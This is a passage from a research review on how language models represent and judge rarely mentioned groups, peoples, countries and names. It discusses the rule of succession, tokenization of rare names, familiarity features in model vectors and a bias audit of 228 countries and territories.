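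Hamilton and Gifford thought that bad acts by the smaller group stood out in memory because both the group and the acts were rare. Later results fit this explanation poorly. *Illusory correlation, group size and memory* (2013) describes an experiment with four groups, in which the effect grew as the groups got smaller. The smallest group had two good acts and no bad ones, so participants had no bad act to remember, but they still put its share of bad behaviour at 38%.

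Costello and Watts explain the effect by sample size. If K of N observed acts are bad and nothing else is known, the best estimate of the true share is (K + 1) / (N + 2). This is the rule of succession, which is the shrinkage formula with k = 2 and m = 0.5. It gives 32% for the larger group and 33% for the smaller one, a much smaller gap than participants reported. To get closer to the reported gap, Costello and Watts assumed that people forget 80% of the statements at random, which gives 36% and 40%. They chose that rate to match the data, so the match is weak evidence for the assumption.

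In this explanation, estimates move toward 50%, the natural guess of someone who knows nothing. If participants' estimates had moved toward the average for all 39 statements, they would have been 31% for both groups and the effect would have disappeared. The experiment is therefore evidence that people treat small samples cautiously, but it doesn't show that they use a default category. A language model could similarly write about rare groups in a neutral tone, whatever category they belong to. If most text about people is mildly friendly, neutral treatment would leave rare groups slightly worse off.

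A neural network can produce this effect without storing any particular act. In *A Recurrent Connectionist Model of Group Biases* (Van Rooy, Van Overwalle and colleagues, 2003), a small network starts with no connection between either group and good or bad behaviour. Each statement slightly strengthens the matching connection to reduce the network's error. Because the larger group appears in more statements, it develops stronger connections to both kinds of behaviour and a wider gap between them, which makes it look better overall. The difference between the groups fades if both get many more statements, because the connections approach their limits. Results in people are mixed. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* cites one study in which the effect disappeared with longer training and another in which it persisted.

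*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models the same 39-statement design, using two communities of animals, and asked them to pick a teammate from one of the communities. The models picked from the smaller community 15% of the time on average, compared with 46% for people. When both communities had 13 statements, the four models retested chose much more evenly.

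A forced choice exaggerates the size of such an effect. By the rule of succession, the larger community has a slightly higher expected share of good behaviour (68% against 67%), so a model that always chose the community with the higher share would never pick the smaller one. A further test is harder to explain this way. Mai and colleagues gave the larger community a slightly worse record, with 16 good acts and 8 bad ones against 9 and 4, but the four models still picked from the smaller community only 22% to 35% of the time. To justify that preference, the pull toward 50% would have to count as more than about five statements, instead of the two in the rule of succession. The models may simply have favoured the community with more good acts.

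These models were given the statements in a prompt, and learning from training text may work differently. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) found that small transformers handled new cases by applying a rule when they had learned the material in training, but by similarity to the examples when the material was in the prompt.

### Memorised texts and rules from post-training

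A model might also memorise the few texts about a group in its training data without forming any general association. It might then repeat the sympathetic tone of an article about Mandaean refugees only when a prompt resembles the article. A learned association would combine information from different texts and should affect responses to a wider range of prompts.

Another possible explanation is that post-training may have taught the model a general rule, such as "treat minorities with care". A model with this rule would write kindly about Mandaeans because it classifies them as a minority, even if all its training data about them was hostile. It would do the same for a newly invented minority.

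If post-training teaches a rule about minorities, the rule probably wouldn't apply to every prompt. It may work when a prompt names a group but fail when the prompt only hints at one. *Aligning to What?* (2025) examined covert bias, in which a model's answers depend on a speaker's dialect even though the prompt never names a group. Llama 3 and Mistral had very different covert biases before preference training, and both kept most of them afterwards. Even training on preference data translated into African American English changed these biases only slightly.

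### What to look for

The four explanations lead to different expectations about a rarely mentioned group.

| Explanation | Direction of the tone | Similarity among rare groups | Sensitivity to wording | Effect of adding a few documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default category | Follows the category's average, whether friendly or hostile | High within a category, lower between categories | High if the wording suggests a different category, otherwise low | Small |
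| Learned association | Follows the average of the texts about the group | Low, with large differences due to chance | Fairly low, since the association should appear in many kinds of prompt | Large |
| Memorised texts | Follows whichever text the prompt resembles | Low | Very high | Large for prompts that resemble the new documents, small for others |
| Rule from post-training | Careful or kind, whatever the training texts were like | High across all groups that the rule covers | High if the wording affects whether the rule applies | Very small |

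Checking whether the tone is positive or negative is the weakest of these tests, because texts about a group may have much the same tone as texts about its category. A friendly default is also hard to tell from a rule about kindness unless researchers can test the model before post-training.

Similarity among rare groups is more informative, and a researcher can measure it without knowing the tone of the training texts. If many groups in one category have five documents each, and tone varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.7, the groups' average tones will have a standard deviation of about 0.31 by chance alone. A model that relied entirely on learned associations would reproduce that variation. With k = 50, the texts about each group make up only an eleventh of the estimate, so the standard deviation would shrink to about 0.03.

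The formula also shows how much a few new documents should change the estimate. Suppose a group has five documents with an average tone of −0.5 and gets five more with an average of +0.5. With no default, the estimate rises from −0.5 to 0. With a category average of +0.1 and k = 50, it rises by only about 0.04.

The timing of the new documents could make this test's results hard to interpret. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021) found in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* that a model's stereotypes can shift quickly after further training on news articles. A large change after such training might mean that the model relies on learned associations, or only that recent text has a strong influence. It would be better to mix the new documents into pretraining.

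More than one explanation may also apply to the same model. It could recall an old news story when a prompt looks like news, use a default when the prompt contains a loan application, and follow a rule about minorities when a user asks its opinion of them.

### An experiment with invented groups

These explanations are hard to separate by studying real groups, because how often a group appears in the training text is correlated with other things, such as its wealth and language. A decisive experiment would train models on text about invented groups and independently vary how often each group is mentioned and in what tone.

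Researchers could start with three invented categories, such as island peoples, religions and mountain peoples. Each category would have several common groups that each appear in thousands of documents, and the tone of these documents would be friendly in one category, neutral in another and hostile in the third. The researchers would then add rare groups to every category, each appearing in 5, 50 or 500 documents with a hostile, neutral or friendly average tone. Five groups for every combination of category, document count and tone would make 135 rare groups and about 25,000 documents, which is very little text for pretraining. Some further groups would have no documents, and the prompt would state their category.

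The names should be made-up words, and the researchers should reassign them in each training run in case one sounds unpleasant. They would then run name-swap tests before and after post-training, using some prompts that resemble the documents and some that don't.

If the models use defaults, all the groups with five documents will get roughly the tone of their category. As the number of documents rises, the tone for groups with hostile texts will diverge from the tone for groups with friendly ones, and the number at which it is halfway from the category's tone to that of the group's own texts is an estimate of k. If the models use learned associations, the tones will already differ at five documents, though with a lot of scatter. If the models have only memorised texts, the differences will appear mainly in prompts that resemble those texts. If a rule from post-training is responsible, groups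 that the pretrained model treated very differently will get similar treatment after post-training.

Several experiments use part of this design. Lu and Zhang varied how often their invented people appeared, but not the tone of the biographies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the tone of pretraining text about AI systems, in models with 6.9 billion parameters. More documents about AI behaving well reduced the models' rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and more documents about AI behaving badly increased it. Post-training weakened these effects without removing them. But AI systems are not a rare subject, and the experiment measured how the models behaved rather than how they treat a group they write about.

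*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes an experiment on small models in which every sentence with a gendered word was copied with the gender reversed. The copies made the corpus about 59% larger and prevented the growth in gender bias that otherwise occurred during training. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced bias only slightly, so the content of the added text mattered more than its amount. But the reversed sentences changed both how often each gender appeared and what the text said about it, so the experiment can't separate the effects of frequency and tone.

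Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing defaults in *Latent Taxonomies*. They made up eight things with nonsense names and arranged them in a family tree, so that close relatives shared more properties. They described these properties in ordinary sentences, without naming the categories, and mixed the sentences into the continued pretraining of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. One of the things also had a property that was never mentioned for its closest relative. The models still rated that property as more likely for the relative than properties they had seen only in more distant things. This preference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties, so the models had evidently learned the categories from those properties. The researchers could also recover the whole family tree from the internal vectors of a 1-billion-parameter model,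 as Saxe and colleagues' theory would suggest.

This is good evidence that learning to predict text can produce defaults, but the invented things were not rare. Each fact appeared in each of 5,000 training batches, and all the things got equal coverage. The properties were nonsense words with no tone, so the experiment can't show how many hostile documents it takes to override a friendly category.

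Sobotka and colleagues also found that a few examples in the prompt could override the categories a model had learned in training. A model might therefore apply a different default to Mandaeans when the prompt introduces them as a religious minority than when it introduces them as Iraqis.

The effect of model size is harder to predict. With the same training text, larger models relied less on categories, possibly because they memorised individual facts more quickly. But models relied more on categories if they had already been through longer ordinary pretraining. The largest current models have far more parameters and far more pretraining than the ones in this experiment, so their defaults could be weaker or stronger.

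## How does a model represent a group it has seldom seen?

Sobotka and colleagues recovered a family tree from a model's internal vectors. Researchers can also look for defaults in these vectors by checking how similar they are for different groups. If the vector for Haiti is close to those for many other countries, the model has little to distinguish Haiti from them and will probably write about them all in much the same way. Most of this research concerns country names, first names and pronouns, so it bears only indirectly on small peoples and obscure animals.

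### From letters to vectors

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces for a model, splits rare names because of how developers build its vocabulary. They usually use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, until the vocabulary reaches a set size.

During training, the model learns a vector for each piece, called its embedding. A piece starts with the same embedding wherever it appears, so a piece of a rare name carries whatever the model learned about it from other words. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) gives the example of "Andorra", which one tokenizer splits into "And" and "orra", so the country's name begins with the embedding of the conjunction "And".

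Later layers can repair much of this damage. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took the vector at the last piece of a split word and inserted it into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. If the model wrote out the whole word, that one vector must have contained it. Vectors from layers 5 to 7 of Llama 2 passed this test for 64% of words, but for 22.6% of words, no layer's vector passed. These failures presumably include many rare names.

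*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traces how twelve models join the pieces of a word. In an early layer, attention (the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text) carries a weak signal from the earlier pieces to the last one. The next part of the layer combines this signal with the last piece's embedding.

Models sometimes fail to join the pieces of a word. Llama 2 correctly joins "ad" and "vanced" into "advanced". But when the word is split into "advance" and "d", it predicts that "raft" or "iet" comes next, as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Busigin and Pinter tested only words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, because they needed the intact word for comparison, so the failure rate for names that the tokenizer always splits is unknown.

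If a model failed to join the pieces of "Mandaean", its tone might depend on what the last piece means elsewhere. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) notes that one word part can belong to several words, which makes such mix-ups more likely. The tone would then come from how the name happens to be spelled, which is not covered by any of the four explanations in the previous section (a default category, a learned association, memorised texts or a rule from post-training).

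### Country names in BERT

Zhou and colleagues did the fullest study of how frequency affects the representation of groups. They used BERT, an older Google model that learns by filling in missing words instead of continuing a text. They estimated how often each country's name occurred in BERT's training text, which came from Wikipedia and books, and counted the pieces into which BERT splits the names of the 193 members of the United Nations.

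| Pieces in the name | Countries | Average mentions | Average GDP (billion dollars) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 74,882 | 431 | Uzbekistan |
| 2 | 32 | 68,148 | 871 | Comoros |
| 3 | 15 | 8,711 | 35 | Grenada |
| 4 or more | 12 | 4,309 | 15 | Eswatini |

The averages for two pieces are high because "United States" counts as two. Even with such exceptions, frequency explained 38% of the variation in the number of pieces. The line that fitted best was:

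pieces ≈ 7.17 − 0.55 · ln(mentions)

By this formula, the name of a country with 1,000 mentions has about 3.4 pieces, and the name of one with 50,000 has about 1.2. City names were more uneven. Of the 64 British cities with over 100,000 people, 53 had a piece of their own, but of the 89 in Nigeria, only Lagos did.

To compare the vectors themselves, Zhou and colleagues used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

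cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A similarity of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The average similarity between two names was 0.610 among the rarest tenth of country names, compared with 0.582 among the most frequent tenth. Haiti had a similarity of at least 0.7 with 59 other countries, while France did with 21. This comparison covered only the 134 one-piece names, so the splitting of names into pieces can't be the cause of the difference.

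The effect is real but small. Frequency explained about 8% of the variation in how similar a country was to all the others, and about 9% when every name appeared in the same set of sentences. In those shared sentences, a country with ten times as many mentions had an average similarity about 0.006 lower. In ordinary Wikipedia sentences the difference was about 0.014, so part of that difference probably came from the content of the sentences about each country.

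Names split into several pieces were more alike than whole names when Zhou and colleagues averaged the vectors of the pieces (0.668 against 0.628), but less alike when they used only the vector of the first piece (0.589 against 0.625).

These results weakly support the idea of a default category. A model that treats rare countries as typical members of a class should give them similar vectors, and BERT does so slightly. But an average over all countries doesn't show which class is involved. Haiti's vector might be close to those of its Caribbean neighbours, or of other countries that mostly appear in news about disasters. In the second case, the vectors would be similar because the model had learned similar associations for each country.

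Zhou and colleagues also hid country names in Wikipedia sentences, with 100 sentences for each single-token name, and had BERT fill the gap. BERT recovered 42% of the names of frequently mentioned countries and 26% of the names of rarely mentioned ones. Their appendix gives the same two figures for the richest and poorest quarters of countries, so the groups may have been based on wealth instead. Frequency is hard to separate from wealth anyway, since its correlation with GDP was 0.82. The ten names BERT guessed most often made up 25% of its guesses, and the ten it guessed least often made up 2%.

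When the sentence was about the poorest country in the world, BERT's predictions included China, India and Brazil. These look more like the preference for familiar names that Chan and colleagues found in small models early in training than like the use of a default category, which would have produced a typical poor country. That preference can evidently override what a model has learned about the category.

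### More text about twenty countries

A larger corpus didn't close the gap. A version of BERT also trained on Wikipedia in 104 other languages recovered 29% of the names of rich countries and 15% of the names of poor ones. RoBERTa, a similar model trained on over 160 gigabytes of additional text, recovered 39% and 14%. The extra text probably had the same imbalances as the original.

Targeted training worked better. Zhou and colleagues picked 20 countries at random, including India and Barbados, and trained BERT further on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences about each. Accuracy rose from 31.75% to 44.55% on these countries but fell from 31.56% to 28.89% on the others.

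Part of the gain seems to have come from BERT guessing the 20 countries more often. They are about 15% of the one-piece names, but their share of BERT's guesses rose from 18% to 44%. BERT may have learned more about Senegal from the extra sentences, or it may have learned only that "Senegal" was now a more likely answer. The experiment didn't measure whether the vectors for these countries became more distinct, which would have been a better test of whether BERT had moved away from a default.

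Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers offer representational guarantees, meaning a minimum quality of representation for important names, however rarely they appear. Such a guarantee might require that every country's name be a single piece, that its vector differ enough from the others, and that the model can produce the name when it is the right answer. They leave the details to future work.

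A developer can easily check whether the tokenizer keeps a name as a single piece. A minimum distance between vectors is a less useful target, because two vectors can differ in ways that don't affect what the model writes, and a hostile learned association would also make a group's vector more distinct. Keeping a name as a single piece isn't always an advantage, as Naous and Xu found with Arabic place names.

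### Rare first names

If only a few passages in a model's training data contain a name, the model might reproduce those passages' associations wherever the name appears. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) argued in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* that this happens with first names. They studied 3,757 American names in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet, all from 2018 to 2020. BERT's tokenizer kept 62% of white men's names whole, but only 8% of Black women's.

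In one study, researchers took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing the name Taylor, such as "I saw Taylor last week", and replaced Taylor with each of the other names in the study. For each name, they measured how similar its vectors were across the 1,000 sentences. The vectors of rare names changed less from sentence to sentence in all four models tested. The correlation between a name's frequency and this similarity ranged from −0.52 to −0.76, depending on the model and layer.

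Splitting names into pieces may account for some of this. Wolfe and Caliskan joined the vectors of a split name end to end, and the second piece's context varies less because it always follows the same first piece. But the result also fits two of the explanations. The model might have memorised a few passages about Latisha and draw on them whatever the sentence, or it might treat Latisha as a generic unfamiliar name by default, which would also make the name's vectors similar across sentences.

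Wolfe and Caliskan preferred the explanation based on memorised passages, which they called overfitting. Their reason was that the vectors of rare names seemed to move further from their starting embeddings as they passed through the layers, as if the model were pulling them toward something it had stored. However, *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) reported that a bug had affected this measurement, and that the link between frequency and movement was no longer statistically significant once the bug was fixed. The finding that rare names vary less still holds, but it is no longer evidence for memorised texts over a default.

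Wolfe and Caliskan also reported that rarer minority names were closer to unpleasant words in BERT. The correlation between frequency and pleasantness was 0.49 in a test with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, but −0.02 in a test with eight of each. In GPT-2, both correlations were near zero. Only two of the eight correlations across the four models were above 0.2, so the results are too inconsistent to support any of the explanations.

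Later work makes it unlikely that the way names are split into pieces fully explains how models treat them. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) found that models treated names from different demographic groups differently even when the names had the same number of pieces, though the number of pieces also made a difference within a group. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between two names in a sentence. They generally favoured more popular names and names more associated with white people, but the number of pieces had no clear effect. The order of the names mattered most, so a name-swap test that offers a choice should present the names in both orders.

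### When the model misses the category

A model can apply a default only if it recognises which category a word belongs to. It can fail to recognise "xe", which some nonbinary people use in place of "he" or "she", as a pronoun. Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, found that a standard tokenizer keeps "him" and "her" whole but splits "xem" into "x" and "em", and "xir" into "x" and "ir".

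Researchers gave Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, short texts that stated a person's pronouns and then left a gap for one of them. Whatever their size, the models chose the right form of "he" at least 73% of the time and the right form of "xe" less than 1% of the time. They also often chose sentences that wrongly put a word such as "the" or "these" before the pronoun. The smallest model made this mistake in 85% of cases with "xe" and 24% with "he". It had apparently not learned that "xe" was a pronoun.

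Ovalle and colleagues fixed the splitting by adding a new piece for each form of "xe", with a random embedding. They then trained the smallest model further on Wikipedia biographies with 10% of the pronouns changed to forms of "xe". Some versions kept the old tokenizer. In others, the training changed only the embeddings. The table shows how often each version used "xe" correctly.

| What the training changed | Old tokenizer | One piece for each form |
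|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 14.5% | 37.8% |
| Only the embeddings | 16.8% | 53.6% |

Both columns used the same biographies, so the difference between them comes from tokenization, not the number of mentions. When the whole model was trained, the version with new pieces also put words like "the" before "xe" in 27% of cases, compared with 89% with the old tokenizer. The best score was 58.4% when half of the pronouns were changed instead of a tenth. Accuracy on other pronouns fell, from 97% to 85% for "he" in the version that scored 53.6% on "xe".

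Changing only the embeddings worked, which is good evidence for a helpful default. Everything the model had learned about grammar stayed fixed, so the new pieces could work as pronouns only by using what it had already learned from "he" and "she". The extra training in effect placed "xe" in the category of pronouns.

Something similar might be true of a rarely mentioned people. If a model doesn't recognise "Mandaean" as the name of a religious community, it can't apply its default for religious minorities, or any rule from post-training about treating them with care. Stating the category in the prompt would then change the answer a lot. Pronouns are an easier case, though, because they all follow nearly the same grammar, while religious minorities have much less in common.

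### Features for known and unknown names

Newer studies have found that models represent whether they know a name, in addition to what they know about it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's vector as a sum of a few features, chosen from many thousands:

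x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, each a is the strength of that feature in the current text, and b is a constant. Most of the strengths are zero.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four types, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. In the smallest Gemma model, the feature for unknown names responded to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

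Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features while the model was answering. Raising the unknown feature made the smallest Gemma model refuse nearly every question, including one about a famous player. Raising the known feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. Effects in the larger Gemma model and Llama were similar but weaker. They had found the features with autoencoders trained on the pretrained model, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have taught the model to refuse using a distinction it had already learned in pretraining.

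The unknown feature also reduced how much attention later layers gave to the name, especially in the parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about it. This is the most direct evidence so far of how a default could arise. If less information flows from the name, the answer has to depend more on the rest of the prompt, such as the words "island nation" or "religious minority". But Ferrando and colleagues measured facts and refusals, so applying their findings to tone is an inference.

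### Does familiarity rise gradually?

A group that appears in fifty documents is only partly known to a model, so it matters whether the familiarity signal has degrees. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve models on 1,200 real Polish people and cities, from obscure to famous, and 240 invented ones. Before each model began to answer, a simple classifier estimated from its internal vectors how familiar the name was.

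The classifiers could separate real names from invented ones in every family of models. But their scores rose steadily with fame only in models with extra training on Polish text, where the average correlation with Wikipedia page views was between 0.28 and 0.57. In the multilingual models Gemma 4 and Qwen3, it was at most 0.11. The extra training appears to be the cause, since the correlation for one version of Llama 3.1 rose from 0.19 to 0.36 after further training on Polish. A general-purpose model's representations may distinguish an obscure Polish writer from an invented one, but barely from a famous one.

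If the same is true of peoples, models may not move smoothly from a default to a learned association as mentions increase, as the shrinkage formula assumes they do. Many moderately rare groups might get nearly the same treatment until the training data contains enough about them. This remains a guess, because Brzezinka measured familiarity, not tone.

### Refusing or guessing

A model can recognise that a name is unfamiliar without acting on it. Of the four models whose answers Brzezinka examined, three answered all 1,600 times, and most of their answers were wrong. Only Gemma 4 ever declined, on 52% to 64% of questions about real people and 3% of questions about cities. A rule from post-training would produce this pattern, in which the model's caution depends on what type of thing the question is about as well as on how much the model knows.

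When Brzezinka lowered the familiarity signal in Gemma 4 for well-known athletes, refusals rose from 24% to 100%. When he raised it for obscure and invented athletes, refusals fell from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. The details in those biographies most likely come from what is typical of Polish athletes. Comparing the invented lives with real ones would be a good test for such defaults, but Brzezinka recorded only whether the model refused.

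*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason models often guess. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, earlier parts of the network pushed toward giving an answer, and later parts pushed against it if the question was unanswerable. The later push was often too weak, and on average the models still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. These questions covered many subjects, so the rate for rare groups could be quite different.

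Some commercial models are far more cautious. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other things, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the questions. This caution does little to protect a rarely mentioned group, because questions about the group's value are seldom factual. A model can decline to say when the Mandaeans' main scripture was written, but if asked to score a loan application from a Mandaean, it will probably give a score, and the unfamiliar name may affect that score without the answer showing it.

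Researchers could test this by raising the unknown feature on the name of a well-known group. They should use a pretrained model, which hasn't yet learned to refuse, and have it continue an opening such as "The American grandmother worked as". If the model has a default category, the regard in its continuations should move toward the average for similar nationalities, whether that is higher or lower than its usual regard for Americans. If the model instead becomes more neutral, it should do so for every group, including those in categories it usually describes with hostility.

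## Do models judge rarely mentioned groups more harshly?

Models do not always judge rarely mentioned groups more harshly. Several older models wrote more kindly about Alaska Natives and Zoroastrians than about Black people and atheists, who appear in far more text. Studies of countries give mixed evidence. Models rate poor countries worse than rich ones, and poor countries appear less often in training text, but the countries with the very worst ratings are constantly in the news.

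### An audit of 228 countries and territories

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) describes a name-swap test with about 1.9 billion data points. The test used the names of 228 countries and territories, 984 politicians and 1,200 companies, with prompts in English, Russian and Chinese. It covered 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the newest dated from April 2025.

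For each task, another model wrote about 1,000 sentences with an X in place of the name. In one sentence about credibility, X publishes an ambitious plan, but its "funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification". The right answer is "not credible" whether X is Sweden or Algeria, so any difference between the answers comes from the name. The other country tasks were to judge the sentiment of a sentence, the urgency of a humanitarian crisis and the seriousness of a breach of international law.

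Each possible answer has a weight, which is higher for better answers. "Credible" counts as 2 and "not credible" as 1. If a model gives "credible" a probability of 20% for Algeria, Algeria's raw score s for that sentence is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. The bias score compares this with the other countries:

bias = (s − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average raw score of all countries in that sentence, and σ is their standard deviation. If μ is 1.3 and σ is 0.1, Algeria's bias is −1. A country's overall score is its average over all sentences and tasks.

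Western industrialised countries scored +0.277 on average, and countries in the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) scored −0.053. The scores always average zero across all countries, so they can't show whether the models favour Western countries or penalise the others.

If σ is small, a large bias score may also reflect only a tiny change in the model's answers. But for some countries, the name changed enough answers to make the models noticeably less accurate. Their F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.10 below the average for North Korea. The models were also significantly less accurate for countries in the poorest quarter.

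| Highest bias scores | | Lowest bias scores | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | +0.62 | North Korea | −1.26 |
| Denmark | +0.60 | Gaza Strip | −1.01 |
| Norway | +0.58 | Syria | −0.91 |
| Switzerland | +0.58 | Russia | −0.54 |
| Finland | +0.56 | Venezuela | −0.53 |

The five places with the lowest scores all get heavy news coverage, much of it about war, repression or economic collapse, so a model has plenty of text from which to learn a hostile association with each. If models judged little-known countries harshly by default, places like Tuvalu or the Comoros should have the lowest scores instead.

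In the task about international law, the models tended to judge breaches by the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom more severely than the same breaches by less powerful countries. Similarly, they were more likely to see serious regulatory violations by European companies than by African ones, although they rated the European companies' products more highly. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that the models associate prominence with scrutiny. A little-known company seems to have no reputation, good or bad, so the models treat it fairly neutrally.

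Some companies don't fit this pattern. PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, scored lowest, and it has had a lot of bad press. But the next lowest, Zimbabwe Defence Industries and National Railways of Zimbabwe, probably appear much less often in English text. Their names reveal their country and industry, so the models may have used a harsh default based on what they had learned about Zimbabwe. A few hostile articles about the companies themselves could have had the same effect.

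### Which names get the same treatment?

If models rely on defaults, they should treat the rare groups in a category alike. In an appendix, Elbouanani and colleagues took each country's raw scores for all the sentences and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of countries. They then plotted the countries so that those with similar scores appear close together.

African countries were mostly near one another on this map. Island territories such as New Caledonia, Réunion, Anguilla and Saint Helena formed a separate cluster, although they lie in three oceans. They have little in common except being small islands under French or British rule, so a single default for such places would explain the cluster well.

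However, the countries of Western Europe formed one of the densest clusters on the map, even though the training data contained a lot of text about each of them. This is probably because texts about these countries have a similar tone. The same could be true of the islands if most pages about them are travel guides and encyclopedia entries. Similar treatment is good evidence for a default only when the tone of the texts varies from place to place, and the audit didn't measure whether it does.

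The pairs of politicians that the models treated most alike usually shared a first name. Rafael Palacios and Rafael Aguilar, for example, had a similarity score of 0.975. Brian Stanley, who is Irish, and Brian Burston, who is Australian, scored 0.973. Elbouanani and colleagues think that a model relies on the first name when it has little specific information about a politician.

Some famous politicians were similar for other reasons. Jeremy Corbyn resembled Jean-Luc Mélenchon, another left-wing leader, and Donald Trump resembled Nicolás Maduro, whom the paper describes as having a similar rhetorical style. This contrast fits the idea that models move from defaults to learned associations as they read more about someone. But the researchers counted mentions in a large news corpus only to select prominent politicians. They didn't check whether the models treated the less mentioned ones according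 to first name.

### The effect of instruction tuning

Four of the 16 models were pretrained without instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The audit found that instruction tuning weakened the biases but didn't change their direction. For example, the tuned versions of two Qwen3 models had scores closer to zero than the pretrained versions but still favoured rich countries over poor ones.

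It is unclear how much weaker the biases were with instruction tuning. Elbouanani and colleagues give the average size of the bias as 0.346 with instruction tuning and 0.432 without it, but they give the same two numbers for how much the bias varied between languages, so at least one pair is probably a mistake. Both numbers are also well above the average size they report for English prompts (0.203), where the bias was strongest.

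The gap between rich and poor countries only narrowed. This still matters for the question of defaults, because the gap should have closed or reversed if post-training had taught the models a strong rule about treating poor countries with care.

### Rare groups that models treat kindly

The regard tests by Esiobu and colleagues are the best evidence that models are not generally harsher toward rare groups. For hundreds of identity terms, the researchers measured how often a model's continuations showed negative regard. For the largest model they tested in each of five families, they then listed the five terms with the least negative regard and the five with the most. The table shows how many of the five models had a given term in each list.

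| Term | Among the five least negative | Among the five most negative |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska Native | 5 models | 0 |
| Native Hawaiian | 5 | 0 |
| Pacific Islander | 4 | 0 |
| Latine | 2 | 0 |
| white | 0 | 2 |
| Latina | 0 | 3 |
| Latino | 0 | 3 |
| Black | 0 | 4 |
| Bahá'í | 4 | 0 |
| Zoroastrian | 3 | 0 |
| Scientologist | 0 | 3 |
| atheist | 0 | 5 |
| Satanist | 0 | 5 |

"Black" is the second most common racial term in the corpora the researchers examined, while "Alaska Native" and "Native Hawaiian" aren't in the top ten. None of these models had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a rule learned there can't explain why they treat Indigenous groups kindly.

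Esiobu and colleagues observed that models tended to show less negative regard for multi-word names of specific Indigenous groups than for single-word names such as "Latino" and "Black". The wording may matter because people use long and short names in different kinds of text. "Native Hawaiian" is probably most common in official documents and articles about culture, while "Black" also appears in many crime reports. The pattern has exceptions. "Middle Eastern" and "East Asian" were each among the most negative terms for two models, and the single word "Desi" was among the least negative for one.

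For BlenderBot 3, a chatbot model from 2022, "Latino" had the most negative regard of all the racial and ethnic terms, and "Latine", a rare gender-neutral form of the word, had the least. The two words refer to the same people, so the model's tone for the common name evidently didn't carry over to the rare one.

The model may not have recognised "Latine" as the name of an ethnic group, or its training data may have included the word mainly in friendly texts by people who care about inclusive language. Short forms such as "ace" and "pan" also got less negative regard than "asexual" and "pansexual", and Esiobu and colleagues note that "pan" can also mean a cooking implement. In such cases, less negative regard may only mean that the model did not recognise the word as the name of a group.

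Models also treated small religions such as Bahá'ís, Zoroastrians, Scientologists and Satanists very differently from one another. This suggests that they had learned associations with particular groups rather than applying one default to all small religions, although a model could also guess a good deal from the word "Satan" inside "Satanist".

### Names that mean nothing

The list of identity terms also included a handful of nonsense words, such as "blicket" and "coodle", as a baseline, though a few, such as "tannin", are real words that don't describe people. Using these terms is close to testing a group that never appears in a model's training data. For each model, Esiobu and colleagues reported a 95% confidence interval for the nonsense word with the most negative regard.

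| Model | Negative regard, all terms | Negative regard, worst nonsense word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 18.5% | 12.5–21.9% |
| OPT-175B | 33.7% | 27.0–40.2% |
| BlenderBot 3 (175B) | 29.7% | 23.4–34.7% |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 18.5% | 12.2–21.6% |
| LLaMA (7B) | 23.4% | 15.9–26.3% |

The nonsense word that got the most negative regard got about as much as the average term, and the other nonsense words got less. An unknown name therefore doesn't seem to make a model's output hostile.

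The average is an easy standard to meet because it includes terms such as "hideous" and "a drug addict". Ordinary groups make a fairer comparison. GPT-2 XL showed negative regard in 11–13% of continuations about Indigenous people, 13–14% about white people and 18% about Black people. Its worst nonsense word, at about 17%, falls within this range. Real groups also differ from nonsense words like "blicket" because the prompt or the group's name often reveals what kind of group it is. These results therefore show how the model treats a word it has no information about, but not how it treats an unfamiliar group that it can identify as, say, a Middle Eastern minority.

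### A weak test of frequency

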